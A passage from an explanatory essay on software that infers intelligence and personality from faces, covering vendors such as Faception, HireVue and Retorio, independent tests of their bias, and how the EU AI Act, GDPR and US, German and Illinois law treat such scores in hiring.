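Low intelligence also carries an unusual stigma among the traits that programs try to predict. Few people think less of someone for being introverted, but many treat a person they consider stupid as if that person mattered less, and stop asking for their opinion. Low conscientiousness is stigmatized too, but as laziness, which people blame on the person. Someone with a low IQ has done nothing to deserve blame and cannot easily remove the stigma by trying harder.

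Many people have long treated IQ as a measure of worth, and accurate face readings would make this worse than tests do. An IQ score usually stays in a file, whereas anyone with a phone could point it at a waiter and see an estimate. One could object that we should correct the attitude instead of hiding the information, but a society that displayed everyone's IQ would probably strengthen the attitude.

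The purpose of the reading also matters. Alfred Binet developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905 to find French schoolchildren who needed extra help. If a program could reliably spot such children from a photograph, and a school used it with their parents' agreement to offer a proper test and more teaching, the children would have little to complain about. If the school used the same reading to turn them away, they would have the same complaints as Ana and, as children, could do much less about it.

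## Where are such systems used, and what does the law allow?

No company sells a program nearly as accurate as the one that rejected Ana. But for about a decade, companies have sold software that they say can infer ability or character from faces, and employers have used some of it to screen applicants.

### Faception's classifiers

According to The Washington Post's *Terrorist or pedophile?* (2016), the Israeli start-up Faception had built 15 programs that each recognised one type of person from a photograph, and its chief executive, Shai Gilboa, put their accuracy at 80 per cent. The types included bingo players, white-collar criminals, terrorists and, according to Practical Ethics' *Hide your face?* (2016), people with a high IQ. Faception also said it had a contract with a homeland security agency to help identify terrorists.

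A program with 80 per cent accuracy would be almost useless for finding terrorists. Suppose it recognises 80 per cent of them and correctly clears 80 per cent of everyone else. In a city of a million people with 100 terrorists, it would flag 80 of the terrorists and about 200,000 innocent people. Only about one in 2,500 of the people flagged would be a terrorist. Gilboa said, however, that he expected governments to combine his results with other sources.

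Faception demonstrated its technology at a poker tournament by comparing photographs of the 50 amateur players with a database of professionals and naming the four it expected to do best. Two of them were among the three finalists. Random picks would do that well only about 1.4 per cent of the time. But this was a single tournament, its organiser shared investors with Faception, and a program can match amateurs to professionals by age or dress as easily as by character.

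The SI Lab's directory entry *Faception Facial Personality Analytics* still listed the product in 2026, but that is not evidence that anyone buys it.

### Scoring applicants on video

HireVue, an American company, had far more influence on hiring. Applicants record answers to set questions, and software rates how suitable they are. The privacy group EPIC complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that HireVue claimed to measure applicants' "cognitive ability" and "psychological traits" with unproven and invasive tools. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company said it collected tens of thousands of data points from each interview, on behalf of more than 700 employers.

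HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* dates the change to March 2020 and reports that the software had measured movements such as smiling and furrowing the brow. HireVue (2021) explained that its language analysis had improved so much that the visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". Its chief executive also told SHRM that the feature was not worth the public concern it caused. If HireVue's research is right, facial movements added almost nothing to what employers could learn from applicants' words. Fortune (2021) reported that HireVue's remaining assessments still ranked applicants' skills and personalities from their speech and choice of words.

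On the same day, HireVue published an audit by an outside firm, which concluded that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias ...". The auditors had examined one assessment for early-career applicants, and the firm told SHRM that it had not audited all of HireVue's algorithms. Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, attribute the end of facial analysis to this audit, but HireVue says it had already dropped facial analysis, independently of the audit.

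Other companies continued to score personality from video. The Munich company Retorio said its software analysed speech, gestures and "micro-expressions" to produce Big Five scores. In a white paper, Retorio explains that it derives personality from how people behave on screen, not from self-reports, so its scores are closer to perceived traits than to measured ones. Academic research gives this approach some support. SIOP's *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments* summarises a study that found some evidence of validity for models trained on observers' ratings, but not for those trained on self-reports. It still advised employers to proceed cautiously.

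### What outside tests found

Journalists at the Bavarian public broadcaster BR tested Retorio's software in 2021 by changing one thing at a time in an applicant's video. According to Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable*, an actress scored lower on conscientiousness when she wore glasses and much lower on neuroticism when she wore a headscarf. When the team darkened a Black woman's video, the software rated her less agreeable and more neurotic. It rated an Asian man much more conscientious and less neurotic in front of a bookshelf than a plain background. Changes to the sound had little effect.

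This design is more informative than a correlation because each pair of videos shows the same person, so a change in the score cannot reflect a change in personality. However, Inverse gives no scores or sample sizes, so its account doesn't show how large the changes were or how much the scores would vary between two recordings of the same performance. Retorio replied that such factors also count "in a normal job interview". That is true of many interviews, but the company advertised a profile of applicants ["irrespective of gender, age & ethnicity"], and a headscarf is evidence of religion and often of ethnicity.

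Drage and Mackereth, of Cambridge, searched the websites and white papers of HireVue, Retorio and myInterview for passages about bias, diversity, race and gender. The companies claimed that software could remove race and gender from hiring and leave only the applicant's personality. Drage and Mackereth argue that race and gender affect how people read a face, a voice or a gesture, so nobody can remove them and leave only personality. Their study did not measure how often the products misjudge people.

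Computer science students at Cambridge built an imitation of such products, the Personality Machine, which anyone can try with their own picture. University of Cambridge's *Claims AI can boost workplace diversity are spurious and dangerous, researchers argue* reports that changes in expression, clothing, lighting and background produced radically different scores. One of the students, Euan Ong, said that such tools often learn spurious links between personality and properties of the image such as brightness. Because the Personality Machine is only an imitation, its failures do not prove that a commercial product fails in the same way. BR's results are better evidence because BR tested a product on sale.

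### What is on sale in 2026

In 2022, Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced that the company's Face service would stop estimating emotions, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and make-up. The functions closed to new customers in June 2022 and to existing ones a year later. Microsoft cited privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions" and the fact that the link between expression and feeling does not generalise across regions and groups. None of the withdrawn functions scored intelligence or personality. Microsoft kept the functions for some accessibility uses, such as an app for people with disabilities.

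Companies still use AI to assess recorded interviews, a practice that Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) describe as widespread in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. Some vendors now advertise that their software ignores the face. TestGorilla, in *Best AI video interview tools*, promotes its own product as scoring answers only on what applicants say. Retorio now describes its software mainly as a coaching tool for sales, service and leadership.

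Newer companies have revived the idea of scoring a single photograph. Facevue.ai sells Big Five scores from one selfie to dating, retail and wellness businesses. In TechRound's *Meet Ali Khosravi, Chief Executive at AI Personality Company Facevue.ai*, Khosravi says its accuracy is "comparable to a friend who knows you" but gives no correlation or sample size. He says the LinkedIn study by Guenzel and colleagues showed that the technology predicts personality consistently, but nobody in that study's main sample took a personality test. He also says users are often astonished by how well the results fit them, but people tend to recognise themselves in almost any flattering description.

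An employer may not need a specialist product to judge applicants by their faces. Dolan (2026), in *Popular AI models use arbitrary facial features to predict criminality*, reports on a study in which popular chatbots relied on arbitrary facial features to judge who was trustworthy, competent or likely to commit crimes. A recruiter who uploads a headshot and asks for an opinion may get an answer that no one has validated for hiring.

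Few vendors disclose how well their scores predict anything. HireVue has published an explanation of how its software works, and HireVue (2023) announced an audit for race and gender bias under a New York City law. Such an audit compares results across groups but does not test whether high scorers do the job better. Rennes School of Business notes that HireVue and another vendor, Vima, check their algorithms against human raters, which shows whether the software agrees with the raters but not whether the raters are right.

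### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans a short list of uses and regulates a longer list of "high-risk" ones. The bans, in Article 5, have applied since February 2025.

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the workplace ban to job applicants too. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, but not from the text of an answer. Conscientiousness and intelligence are not emotions, so the ban probably doesn't cover a program that goes straight from a photograph to a trait score, but it does cover one that first detects anger or nervousness and derives personality from it. The distinction matters for video interviews, because Drage and Mackereth found that Retorio used FaceReader, a program that analyses facial expressions.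 The Act's preamble justifies the ban on the grounds that emotion recognition is unreliable and fails to generalise, and both reasons apply just as well to inferring personality from faces.

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act bans predicting whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits. This clearly covers a classifier meant to identify future terrorists from their faces. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, so an intelligence agency could still buy one.

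Article 5(1)(g) of the EU AI Act bans using biometric data to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. That rules out using Kosinski's model or Wang and Kosinski's on individuals in the EU. The list omits intelligence and personality, and this looks deliberate because the preamble gives personality traits as an example of what biometric categorisation can involve. For systems that sort people by these traits, Article 50 instead requires the user to tell the people exposed to them.

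The ban on social scoring in Article 5(1)(c) of the EU AI Act mentions "inferred or predicted" personality characteristics. It applies when people are evaluated over a period of time and the score leads to bad treatment that is unjustified or occurs in an unrelated setting. The ban probably doesn't cover a single score from one application photograph, but it might cover a service that kept scores on people and sold them to landlords and employers.

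#### High-risk uses

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists systems that evaluate job applicants as high-risk, along with some used in education, credit and policing. A listed system that does only a minor task may not count as high-risk, but one that profiles people, for example by scoring their conscientiousness, always does. The developer of a high-risk system must document it, manage its risks, use suitable data and state its accuracy in the instructions. Employers who use the system must tell applicants about it and assign a competent person to oversee it. People significantly affected by a decision made using a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

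The Act requires hiring software to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no minimum. Developers of this software assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector. Still, a company selling face scores would have to give its customers a written accuracy figure, such as a correlation of 0.24.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Products already on sale by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The amendment also added two bans, but according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* they concern intimate images made without consent and child abuse material.

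### European data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to face scores, regardless of the AI Act's timetable. Employers need a legal basis for processing an applicant's photograph, must say what they will use it for, and must keep personal data accurate.

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to biometric data only when an organisation uses it to identify a particular person. An ordinary photograph does not qualify, and a program that scores personality without trying to identify anyone probably falls outside the article too. The article would apply if the program also inferred someone's ethnicity or health. The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly and does not require that it be used for identification.

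Article 22 is more useful to applicants. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human involvement as an example. The right has exceptions, including explicit consent, but the person can then demand that a human reconsider the decision. An employer cannot easily avoid the article by having a recruiter click "reject". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if whoever receives it relies on it heavily.

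### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, so applicants depend mainly on discrimination law. In the central case, *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company required workers to pass an intelligence test to get better jobs. The requirement excluded far more Black than white workers, an effect lawyers call disparate impact, and the company could not show that the test had anything to do with the work. The Supreme Court ruled that the requirement was illegal even if the company had not intended to discriminate.

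Under guidelines that federal agencies issued in 1978, a selection rate for one group that is below four-fifths of another's is a warning sign. Face scores could easily fail this test. Suppose an employer interviews the top fifth of applicants by face score, and one of two equally large groups scores 0.2 standard deviations higher on average. About 23 per cent of that group and 17 per cent of the other would get interviews, a ratio of 0.76. The employer would then have to show that the score was related to the job.

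In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Applicants can still sue under the same law, but they have to find out about the score and pay for a lawyer.

The Americans with Disabilities Act bans selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people, unless the criteria are job-related and necessary to the business. Someone with facial paralysis or Parkinson's disease could have a strong claim if a program gave them a lower score for an unusual facial expression. The Act also bans medical examinations before a job offer. In *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), the federal appeals court that covers Illinois treated a psychological questionnaire designed partly to detect mental illness as a medical examination. A neuroticism score might raise the same issue, though an ordinary personality test usually doesn't.

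Low intelligence and disorganisation are not protected characteristics in themselves. An employer may reject people for either trait unless it amounts to a disability or the method disadvantages a protected group.

States and cities have added their own rules. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year and to notify applicants. Maryland requires employers to get a signed waiver from an applicant before using facial recognition to create a template of their face during an interview. Since October 2025, California's discrimination rules have expressly covered software that analyses facial expressions in online interviews. In 2024, Colorado passed a broader law on the use of AI in important decisions, then delayed it.

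### One employer in Germany and in Illinois

Suppose a retailer wants to score the conscientiousness of 1,000 applicants from the photographs on their applications and interview the top 200.

In Germany, the retailer would struggle to argue under the GDPR that the scores are necessary for choosing staff when a questionnaire or a structured interview predicts performance better and intrudes less. Consent is a weak alternative, because German law considers applicants' dependence on the employer when judging whether they agreed freely. Rejecting 800 people on the score alone would also breach Article 22 of the GDPR unless an exception applied. The retailer would need to assess the risks to applicants before using the scores, and if it has a works council (an elected body that represents employees), the council must agree to its selection guidelines.

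The retailer also risks having to pay compensation under German equality law. According to Kliemt (2025), a German employment-law blog, employers could be liable if an AI system discriminates against applicants. If the scores disadvantaged people by ethnic origin, sex, religion, disability, age or sexual identity, the retailer would have to justify them as appropriate and necessary. An applicant who would not have got the job anyway can still claim up to three months' pay. The AI Act's high-risk duties would not yet apply, but its duty to tell people about biometric categorisation probably would.

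In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 would probably matter most. It covers scans of face geometry but excludes photographs, though courts have held that software which measures a face in a photograph can produce such a scan. The retailer would have to publish a policy on how long it keeps the data, explain the purpose in writing and get a signed release from each applicant before scoring. People can sue without proving harm, for $1,000 if the violation was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless or intentional. For 1,000 applicants, that comes to between $1 million and $5 million.

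Some courts have held that the law covers only measurements that could identify someone, so the retailer might argue that a conscientiousness score identifies nobody. That argument is weaker if the retailer's software starts with a face-recognition network, as Keles and colleagues' model does. In 2024 a federal judge in Illinois let job applicants go ahead with a claim that HireVue had scanned their faces without proper consent.

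Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020, requires employers to explain the software and get consent before it analyses an applicant's video. The act would not apply here because the retailer uses photographs. An amendment to the state's Human Rights Act does apply, and since January 2026 it has banned employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups, whatever the employer intended.

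If the scores disadvantaged a group, the retailer would need evidence that they predict job performance. At the estimated correlation of 0.07, it would have to study about 1,600 employees for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. If the scores favoured no group, Illinois law would not require this evidence, and a retailer whose applicants had all signed the release could legally choose among them using a score that measured nothing. In Germany, the GDPR would still require the retailer to show why it needed the score.
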